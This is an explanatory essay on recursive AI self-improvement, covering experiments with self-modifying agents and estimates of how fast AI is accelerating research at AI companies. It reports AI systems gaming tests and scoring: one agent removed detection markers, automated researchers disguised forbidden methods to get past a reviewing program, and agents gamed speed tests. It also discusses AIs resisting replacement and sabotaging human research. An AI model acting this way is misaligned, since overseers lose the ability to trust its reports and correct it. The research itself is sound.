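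Refusing also makes less sense if somebody else will build a more capable AI anyway. Suppose an AI values its present situation at 100, replacement by an unrelated system at 0, and an imperfectly aligned successor of its own at 60. It does better to build the successor if refusing would leave it with more than a 40% chance of being replaced. Salib expects AI systems to cooperate more easily than people do, because they might show each other their code or predict what exact copies of themselves will do, and because there would be few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research. But he acknowledges that they may not be able to understand each other's code, and he expects people to stop running obsolete models, which makes replacement likely.

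Some improvements pose little risk to an AI's goals, such as a provably correct shortcut for multiplying matrices. The AI could also get better hardware or run more copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he warns that a much faster mind might develop new priorities and that large groups of copies might behave in ways none of them intended. These worries are weaker than his main one. A cautious AI could therefore still accelerate research by becoming more efficient, which is all that the simplest growth models require.

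The AI couldn't count on undoing riskier changes if something went wrong. Salib points out on the Alignment Forum that a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep its new goals.

An AI might also not care what its successor wants. The hedonistic and ignorant agents in the chess example don't protect their goals, and a company could train its models to accept replacement. If only some AI systems refused to build successors, the others would build the next generation. Salib's argument gives good reason to think that an autonomous AI with clear goals might hesitate before retraining itself, but only weak reason to expect a pause at an AI company, where people decide and can choose a more cooperative model.

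### What do current models pass on?

Current models can pass on traits that their makers didn't intend them to. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then trained another model, the student, on these numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in a smaller Qwen model, and another group found it in a Gemma model.

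This could matter for self-improvement because companies train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Deleting every mention of an unwanted trait from that text might not stop the trait from spreading. But a fondness for cats is very different from a long-term goal. The effect may also depend on how the student model is trained. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. If this is right, training the whole model might not pass on traits in the same way. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the training service that the researchers used.

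AI systems can also correct some faults deliberately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised requests for harmful help. For each fault, five AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The rules barred copying answers from a stronger model and excluded methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

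For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and for each of those the AI researchers beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

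Another of their experiments was closer to a self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Sonnet's 156). It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and gave the model an alignment score of 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

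This is some evidence against Salib's view that AI will learn to align its successors last. But Sonnet was working towards standards people had chosen, and the experiment didn't test whether the two models had the same goals. The early version of Opus had already had some alignment training. The final score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet had used to choose its solution, so it may overstate how well the result would generalize. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

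Chen and colleagues confirmed that the AI systems doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an AI resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it disguised a forbidden method to try to get it past the program that reviewed its plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the AI systems weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

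A model could also try sincerely to align its successor and still fail. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about errors that both people and AI researchers miss, because a company would then build the next model wrongly believing it was aligned. They argue that many important tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, so their results provide little evidence about those tasks.

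Their experiments also depended on quick feedback. Harder faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for several days, and researchers might need many such runs to see whether a correction worked. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. A company that refused to build the next model before aligning the current one would need longer development cycles, even if its AI researchers kept getting better.

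## What have self-improving programs achieved so far?

Researchers have run many small versions of the self-improvement loop. In each one, part of an AI system changes from round to round, and people fix the rest in advance, including the tasks, the scoring and usually the language model. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), such a loop is recursive if a change the system keeps also affects how it produces the next one. Many systems don't meet this condition, because the procedure that improves them stays the same even as they get better at their tasks.

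Suppose an AI raises its score from 50 to 60 in one round and from 60 to 70 in the next. The improved AI may have been better at finding the second improvement, but the original might have found it too if it had kept working. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes a system that acts better from a procedure that teaches better. To test whether the procedure has improved, researchers have to apply its old and new versions to the same starting system, with the same resources, and compare the results.

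### Early systems

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and became better than any human player. As its neural network improved, so did its opponent. But the rules of the game decided who had won, and the learning method stayed as DeepMind had written it. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that newer systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero apply a similar idea to language models, which invent their own problems and learn by solving them.

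The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (2023), came closer to Good's loop. It started with a short program, the improver, that used a language model to improve other programs according to a scoring rule. The improver then received its own code to improve. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. This dependence on the model resembles von Neumann's expectation that machines above and below a critical size would behave differently.

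*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) described a loop that changed the weights instead. A model answered requests, graded its own answers and then trained on the preferences those grades produced. This reduced the need for human graders, but the next version of the model could learn any mistakes in the grading. Later systems rewrite much larger programs than STOP did, and some change both weights and code.

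### A model as its own judge

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how much a model can gain by grading its own work. The model writes many answers to each question, keeps the ones it judges to be good and trains on them. In the simplest case, the possible gain is:

*generation-verification gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers*

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right. The model approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The kept answers are 75% accurate, so the gap between them and the full set is 15 points. If the successor learns to write answers just like the kept ones, it will also be 75% accurate.

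The next round is harder because the remaining wrong answers are the ones the model judged to be right. If the successor wrote only the kinds of answers the model had kept, and judged them in exactly the same way, it would approve all of them and learn nothing new. To keep improving, it has to become a better judge or find new kinds of answers.

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mainly on mathematics. When they repeated the process, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. Larger models did not take longer to reach this point, but they tended to start with an advantage, because with some grading methods the share of remaining errors they could remove grew roughly with the logarithm of their training compute. The smallest models had no gap, even though they could solve some of the problems.

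Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's answers. The gap was larger when the judge was more capable and smaller when the writer was more capable. A self-improving model's judgement therefore has to keep up with its other abilities. These models are two or more generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be today. A more serious problem for the loop is that larger models stopped improving just as quickly, which suggests that a better starting model would not be enough to keep it going.

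Zhang and colleagues' review, which discusses von Neumann's machines, also covers Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. Its gains, too, levelled off after a few rounds. The more successful systems rely on outside tests.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets such an agent rewrite this software, and uses benchmark tests in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one in each round, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The chosen agent studies logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

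After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model that wrote the changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed.

Two comparisons help to explain the gains. The gains were smaller than with the full system when the original agent wrote every change, even after better agents existed. This is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The gains were also smaller when the researchers removed the archive, so that each change built on the latest version, which fits the earlier argument for keeping old versions.

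One of the project's agents also gamed a test. The researchers were trying to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and this agent scored highly by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. Repeated testing can't catch this error because it is systematic.

A benchmark score may also be a poor guide to how well an agent's descendants will do. Suppose agent A scores 50 and its descendants score 45 and 48, while agent B scores 40 and its descendants score 55 and 60. B has led to better agents despite its lower score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore rates each agent partly by its whole line of descent. Another successor, Hyperagents, puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that rewrites it in one program, so the rewriting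 procedure can change too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach brought gains in several fields.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIDE² rewrote an agent that trains models, designs algorithms and improves other AI agents. Over eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A comparable agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

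The accepted changes were mostly practical. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one kept several strategies going and regularly tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also replaced its growing history with short summaries, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Every version had the same budget for each task, so the gains did not come from a larger budget.

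In this run, however, the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 changes, while the agents under test ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next change, but it could not use its new abilities to propose that change. The run shows that AI can improve a research agent many times in a row, but it does not show that the improvements compound.

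### Improving the code that trains models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that improves algorithms and hardware designs against a fixed evaluator. Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's changes sped up part of the code used to train Gemini and shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. Gemini therefore helped shorten the training of later Gemini models.

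The saving is real but small. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of a 700-fold improvement in training methods between 2019 and 2026 is equivalent to about 1% every four days. This comparison leaves out AlphaEvolve's other improvements, but it shows how much more such a loop would have to contribute before it could drive progress by itself.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is simpler. Srikanth and colleagues describe this kind of loop as one in which an agent repeatedly edits a single piece of code and keeps each edit that improves a test score. The loop automates research, but the agent itself doesn't change. Better training code could make the agent more capable only if somebody used that code to train the agent's own model.

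### Changing the model itself

Zhang and Li built SelfWrite, a system in which a language model edits its own weights directly. Normally, a training program uses examples to calculate how to adjust the weights. In SelfWrite, the model, Qwen3.8-27B, compares its internal activity on mathematics problems it solved with its activity on those it got wrong. It then writes a program that changes some of the weights, for example by removing a pattern that appeared mainly with the wrong answers.

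Each generation produces eight candidate edits. Performance on a fixed set of 500 problems, which the model never sees, determines which edit is kept, and the edited model writes the next candidates. The gains over five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points.

Some of these gains are tiny. The third generation gained 0.1 points by getting two more answers right out of 2,000, counting four answers to each problem. Choosing the best of eight edits also favours lucky scores. Even if all eight were useless and scores differed only by chance, at least one would score higher than the current model about 89% of the time.

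The results on a separate set of 500 problems are therefore better evidence. Accuracy there rose from 76.3% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. This suggests that some of the edits helped, though by less than the 2.5 points gained on the problems used for selection. Zhang and Li did not test whether the edited models wrote better edits than the original, so it isn't clear that the system became better at improving itself.

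*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to changing both the model and its way of improving itself. In Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), one model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, judges the results and designs workflows. A workflow is a written plan that divides a task among several copies of the model and specifies what each copy must report back.

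A MASS cycle has two stages. First, the model tries out workflows on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, and keeps the ones whose results it rates best. It then uses those workflows to do each task many times, ranks the results and trains on records of the best attempts. The records leave out the workflow instructions, so the model learns to work this way without them. The new model replaces the old one in every role in the next cycle. The training method, software tools and tasks stay fixed.

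Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the work of the original model and the models from the first two cycles on three tasks that MASS had not used for training. The first-cycle model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons, not counting ties. The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model in 60.8% and the original in 69.9%.

The model also became better at its other two roles, judging and designing workflows, although it had trained only on records of doing tasks. Its judgements agreed with those of the outside models 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. To test its workflows separately, Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out workflows designed by the first-cycle model. These beat the original model's own workflows in 64% of comparisons. The same model carried out both sets, so the difference came from the workflows.

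Two other systems change both code and weights. According to Tan and colleagues, SIA achieved more by changing both than by changing only the code. Their own design, MetaRSI, can also revise the policy that decides which kind of change to make next. It can therefore change more of its improvement procedure than MASS can, but an evaluator outside the loop still judges the results.

### The results compared

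| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Who or what judged success | Rounds | Result and trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | Model weights | A scoring rule | Several | Rose with GPT-4, fell with weaker models |
| Self-filtering in *Mind the Gap* | Model weights | The grading method | The model itself | A handful | Possible gain fell to zero |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model weights and archive rules | Coding benchmarks | 80 | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; the totals don't show whether gains were shrinking |
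| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and hardware designs | The evaluator | Automatic scoring | One reported saving on Gemini | Training about 1% shorter; no later saving to compare |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Both models and the agent proposing rewrites | Hidden task scores | 99 proposals | Grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778; no gain in the last 14 proposals |
| SelfWrite | Model weights | Editing tools and selection rule | Hidden mathematics problems | 5 | 1.45 points on separate problems; no gain in the last round |
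| MASS | Model weights and workflows | Training method, tools and tasks | The model during the loop, two outside models afterwards | 2 | 69.9% win rate against the original; larger gain in the second cycle |

### Do later rounds gain more?

In MASS, the second cycle brought a larger gain than the first. This could mean that the model was getting better at improving itself, or it could be partly chance, since the evidence covers only two cycles and three test tasks. Other gains in MASS shrank. The score on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, rose by 1.6 points in the first cycle and 1.3 in the second, and the gain in judging fell from 18 points to 2. SelfWrite's gains also grew once, from 0.1 points in the third generation to 0.7 in the fourth, but the fifth generation gained nothing.

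Lee and colleagues found that the model's ability to design workflows limited the loop more than its ability to judge them. Giving the original model a stronger designer led to good workflows much sooner. In the situation Song and colleagues studied, the model's judgement was the limit instead. A loop may lack good ideas or good judgement, depending on the task, and a better judge won't help much if there are few good ideas to choose from.

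The longer runs mostly slowed down. SelfWrite gained 1.7 of its 2.5 points on the selection problems in its first two generations. AIDE² accepted two of its first six proposed rewrites, but took another 79 proposals to find the remaining five. Fewer accepted changes may not mean less progress, since a late change could be large. But we would expect this pattern if the agent's easily fixed faults ran out while the agent fixing them stayed the same.

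Srikanth and colleagues used what they call the ignition test to find out whether an improved agent would do better in the fixing role. They ran the loop for another 50 steps from the version accepted at step 47, with either that version or the engineers' agent proposing the changes, and did this three times for each agent. The average final grades were almost equal, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster.

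Even a clear win would not have shown that the loop could keep gaining speed, because the test compares two agents and doesn't measure how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

A fair test also needs equal resources. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes a system whose later generations inherit tools and procedures from earlier ones. It notes that a separate comparison with the same budget would be needed to show that inheriting them worked better than starting afresh each time. Without one, a rising score may just reflect the number of attempts.

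The test of the workflows from MASS and the comparison in which the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent wrote every change both suggest that improved systems can be better at improving systems like themselves. They are better evidence of this than rising scores alone. Neither shows that this advantage grows faster than the work gets harder. Most of these experiments also change only the software around a fixed model, where the room for improvement is probably small. The slowdown in these experiments is therefore weaker evidence that progress would slow at an AI company, which can train a new model once the software has stopped improving.

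### Do the gains carry over?

Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² on four benchmarks that were not used to choose its rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all of them. One benchmark involved improving a physics-based weather forecast, which was unlike any of the tasks in the loop. These results make it unlikely that AIDE² had just learned the quirks of its own tests.

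Progress between its versions was less consistent. The final agent was the best on two of the benchmarks, but the version from step 47 was better on the other two. So whether the agent improved in the second half of the run depends on how much weight each kind of task deserves.

AIDE² also cheated less as it improved. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains remained when the code was used in a full training program. They classed 21 of the original agent's 38 results (55%) as gaming the speed test, compared with 12 of the final agent's 38 (32%). This may be partly because AIDE² chose its rewrites using scores that the agents could not see, so an agent gained little by exploiting the visible ones. In another case, the final agent repaired a faulty scoring program instead of exploiting it.

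The Darwin Gödel Machine's new features also helped when the agent ran on other models or worked on other programming tasks. This is good evidence that they were general improvements to the agent, although all of the tasks involved code.

MASS improved on four research benchmarks, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a change small enough to be chance. The model had practised research tasks, and most of its clear gains were in similar work. SelfWrite provides even less evidence of transfer to other kinds of task, because its separate test problems came from the same mathematics collection as the problems in its loop.

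Most self-improving systems also work only where results are easy to check. In Tan and colleagues' survey of 45 recent systems, 69% used a target that a machine could check, such as a program's tests or the answer to a mathematics problem. Of the 55 working loops they counted across 22 fields, 53 relied on exact checks, simulations or reproducing a known result. Models did well on knowledge questions in economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decisions, but those fields had almost no working loops because experts have to judge the work.

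MASS is a partial exception, since its model judged open-ended research without an answer key. But the outside judges were language models too, and GPT-5.5 had also written the tasks. If all of these models rate the same kind of report highly, MASS could learn to produce it without doing better research. Human experts or repeated experiments could test this, but they would take much longer than the comparisons MASS relied on.

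## How strong is the feedback in AI companies today, and what do forecasters expect?

The self-improvement loop at an AI company includes all the work of producing a new model. Nobody can rerun a year of that work without AI, so researchers estimate the strength of the feedback indirectly. Some look at how much progress past research effort produced, and others at how much AI now speeds up research.

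### Returns to past research

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of historical data on software and AI algorithms, Erdil et al. (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025). Both estimated that progress would not keep speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and no other feedback, which matches the evidence from agriculture and computer chips. But these estimates don't show whether progress would keep speeding up with AI researchers, whose numbers grow as software improves.

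That depends on whether λ/β, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, is above 1. The answer changes a great deal with the measure of effort, which could be the number of researchers, their pay or the compute they use for experiments. These may have grown at very different rates. The 700-fold improvement in training methods between 2019 and 2026 amounts to about 9.4 doublings. Using two invented growth rates for effort over the same period, the ratio would be about 1.35 if effort doubled every year and about 0.67 if it doubled every six months.

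The measure of efficiency is uncertain too. The 700-fold figure covers only the time it takes to match GPT-2 at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would include performance on useful tasks and account for methods that help large training runs more than small ones. Outsiders also don't know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the biggest gaps in the data, along with how companies divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces.

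### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation for current AI systems, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. On that estimate, the feedback is too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more outside inputs, though they add that it has been getting stronger.

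The threshold exists because each doubling of efficiency makes further progress harder but also produces a more capable model. The first two rows of this table use invented numbers that reproduce the 15% threshold, and the other rows change one of those numbers.

| Productivity gain per index point | Points gained per doubling of efficiency | Added difficulty per doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
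|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 75% | The same |
| 9% | 4 | 75% | 1.24 times as long |
| 9% | 7 | 75% | 0.96 times as long |
| 9% | 4 | 40% | 0.99 times as long |
| 4.4% | 4 | 75% | 1.47 times as long |

In the second row, four points at 9% each make research 41% more productive, too little to offset the 75% increase in difficulty. The loop could pass the threshold if efficiency gains raised capability more, as in the third row, if the difficulty of finding ideas rose more slowly, as in the fourth, or if each point raised productivity more.

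The last row shows what could happen if people overestimate how much AI helps them. Suppose engineers say they have become four times as productive while the index rose 16 points, a gain of about 9% per point. If they had really become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4.4% per point and the loop would be much further from the threshold.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from September 2026, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On their figures, the loop would sustain itself if research productivity responded about 1.7 times as strongly as it does now. Naam expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

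### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI research inside companies comes from the companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said these figures probably overstated the real gain.

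Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that AI does with only high-level supervision. GovAI reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI has made a similar claim, announcing in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". GovAI reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a more general claim in October, telling investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, according to a piece titled *2027* by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist. None of these claims includes a figure for how much faster the models themselves are improving.

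The American research organisation RAND reviewed the public evidence in October 2026 and concluded that it was unclear how much AI was accelerating research (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026). RAND found that companies do not systematically report how much research they have automated, how much compute they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. It also found that no publicly known AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

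In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's later documents for two of its models gave factors of at least 1.5 and about 1.7.

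### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and surveys of how much AI helped each team.

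METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

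METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

The size of the acceleration depends partly on the earlier pace used for comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. For example, a 20-point rise in Anthropic's score over the past year would be 1.9 times as fast as an earlier pace of 10.5 points a year, but only 1.4 times as fast as a pace of 14 points. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low. It also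 suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The estimate also depends heavily on the latest scores, which come from a few new models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had been steady apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. This may be why the acceleration is hard to see from outside.

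METR listed reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it could overstate how much AI has improved in general. But some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR accepted that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models for the work. METR is also not completely independent of the calculation behind the 15% threshold, because Cunningham works at METR.

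Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the company's public account in August had understated the acceleration.

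### A weak loop can still double the pace

METR's estimate is compatible with the 9% figure, because progress could become twice as fast even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

Nine is 60% of 15, so in the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs. If growth in staff and research compute could sustain a pace of 1 without help from AI, feedback from that progress would add 0.6. The extra progress would then feed back too, adding another 0.36, and so on. The total approaches 2.5, so progress would speed up for a while and then settle at 2.5 times the pace that growth in staff and compute could sustain alone.

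| Strength of the feedback compared with the threshold | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 44% | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 100% or more | Keeps rising |

This calculation assumes that outside inputs keep growing at the same rate and that the strength of the feedback doesn't change. If the company stopped adding staff and compute, progress would slow in every row except the last. The current pace therefore can't show whether the loop has momentum. A better test would be how much of the progress continued if those inputs stayed constant.

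The table also allows a rough comparison of METR's findings with Naam's, assuming that Naam measures strength in the same way. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold, its strength is now 10–20% of the threshold, which would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. That is well below the factor of 1.8 implied by METR's central estimate, but close to the 1.24 that AI would contribute if the true acceleration was only 1.3, the lower figure METR mentioned.

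METR's central estimate may even imply that research methods are improving more than twice as fast as before. Suppose the index used to rise by 16 points a year, half from more training compute and half from better methods. If it now rises by 32 points and compute still contributes eight, methods contribute 24, three times as much as before. If AI caused 80% of the 16-point increase, methods are improving about 2.6 times as fast because of AI, which puts the loop at about 60% of the threshold. The agreement with the 9% figure is partly luck, since the split between compute and methods is made up.

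A one-off change could also explain part of the acceleration. Research may speed up suddenly when good coding agents arrive, then slow again as the remaining problems get harder. Researchers would have to follow the pace through several more generations of models to tell such a burst from a strong feedback loop.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they estimated with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If both estimates were right and the newer model scored five points higher on the index, productivity rose by about 15% per point, which is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

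However, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees put little effort into their answers, and a large gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about 1.85 times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to the 26% of research that AI does with little supervision. If this work once took 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, people can spend all their time on the other 74% and finish about 35% more research. The real effect may be larger because AI also helps with the other work, or smaller if companies automate easy tasks that contribute little to the next model.

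Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that the amount of code can increase much more than the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose each research idea takes one day of coding and one day of other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers could test only twice as many ideas and would write twice as much code. If they wrote eight times as much, they would be using at least four times as much code for each idea, unless the other work also became faster. The extra code might improve the results, but it could also go into ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before.

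Experiments with software developers have found much smaller gains than the polls. METR (2026) found that AI tools available in early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. In a later experiment, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by late 2025, and that the gain may have been much larger for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. The developers also had older tools than Anthropic's staff now use, so the results are weak evidence of how much the newest models help, but they give some reason to be cautious about untested estimates.

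Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were getting better at abilities relevant to AI research and that those abilities were getting harder to measure.

Harder research problems or a shortage of compute for experiments could also cancel the benefit of more automation. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop capability from rising over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

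### What forecasters expect

According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 thought that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, and 20 rated it a severe and urgent risk. GovAI's September paper, written by a large group, says that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, and that some experts expect full automation within a few years. None of these claims gives the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen.

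Some forecasters extend the recent trend in automation. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the company could plausibly reach nearly full automation by the end of that year. The date depends on how one extends the trend. A straight line through GovAI's figures of 1% and 26% would reach 100% around November 2027. If instead the ratio of automated to remaining work, which is 26 to 74 at the second figure, kept multiplying at the same rate, AI would do about 92% of the work by January 2027. Both methods assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the trend suggests, but the last tasks may well be the hardest, since AI companies presumably automate the easiest work first.

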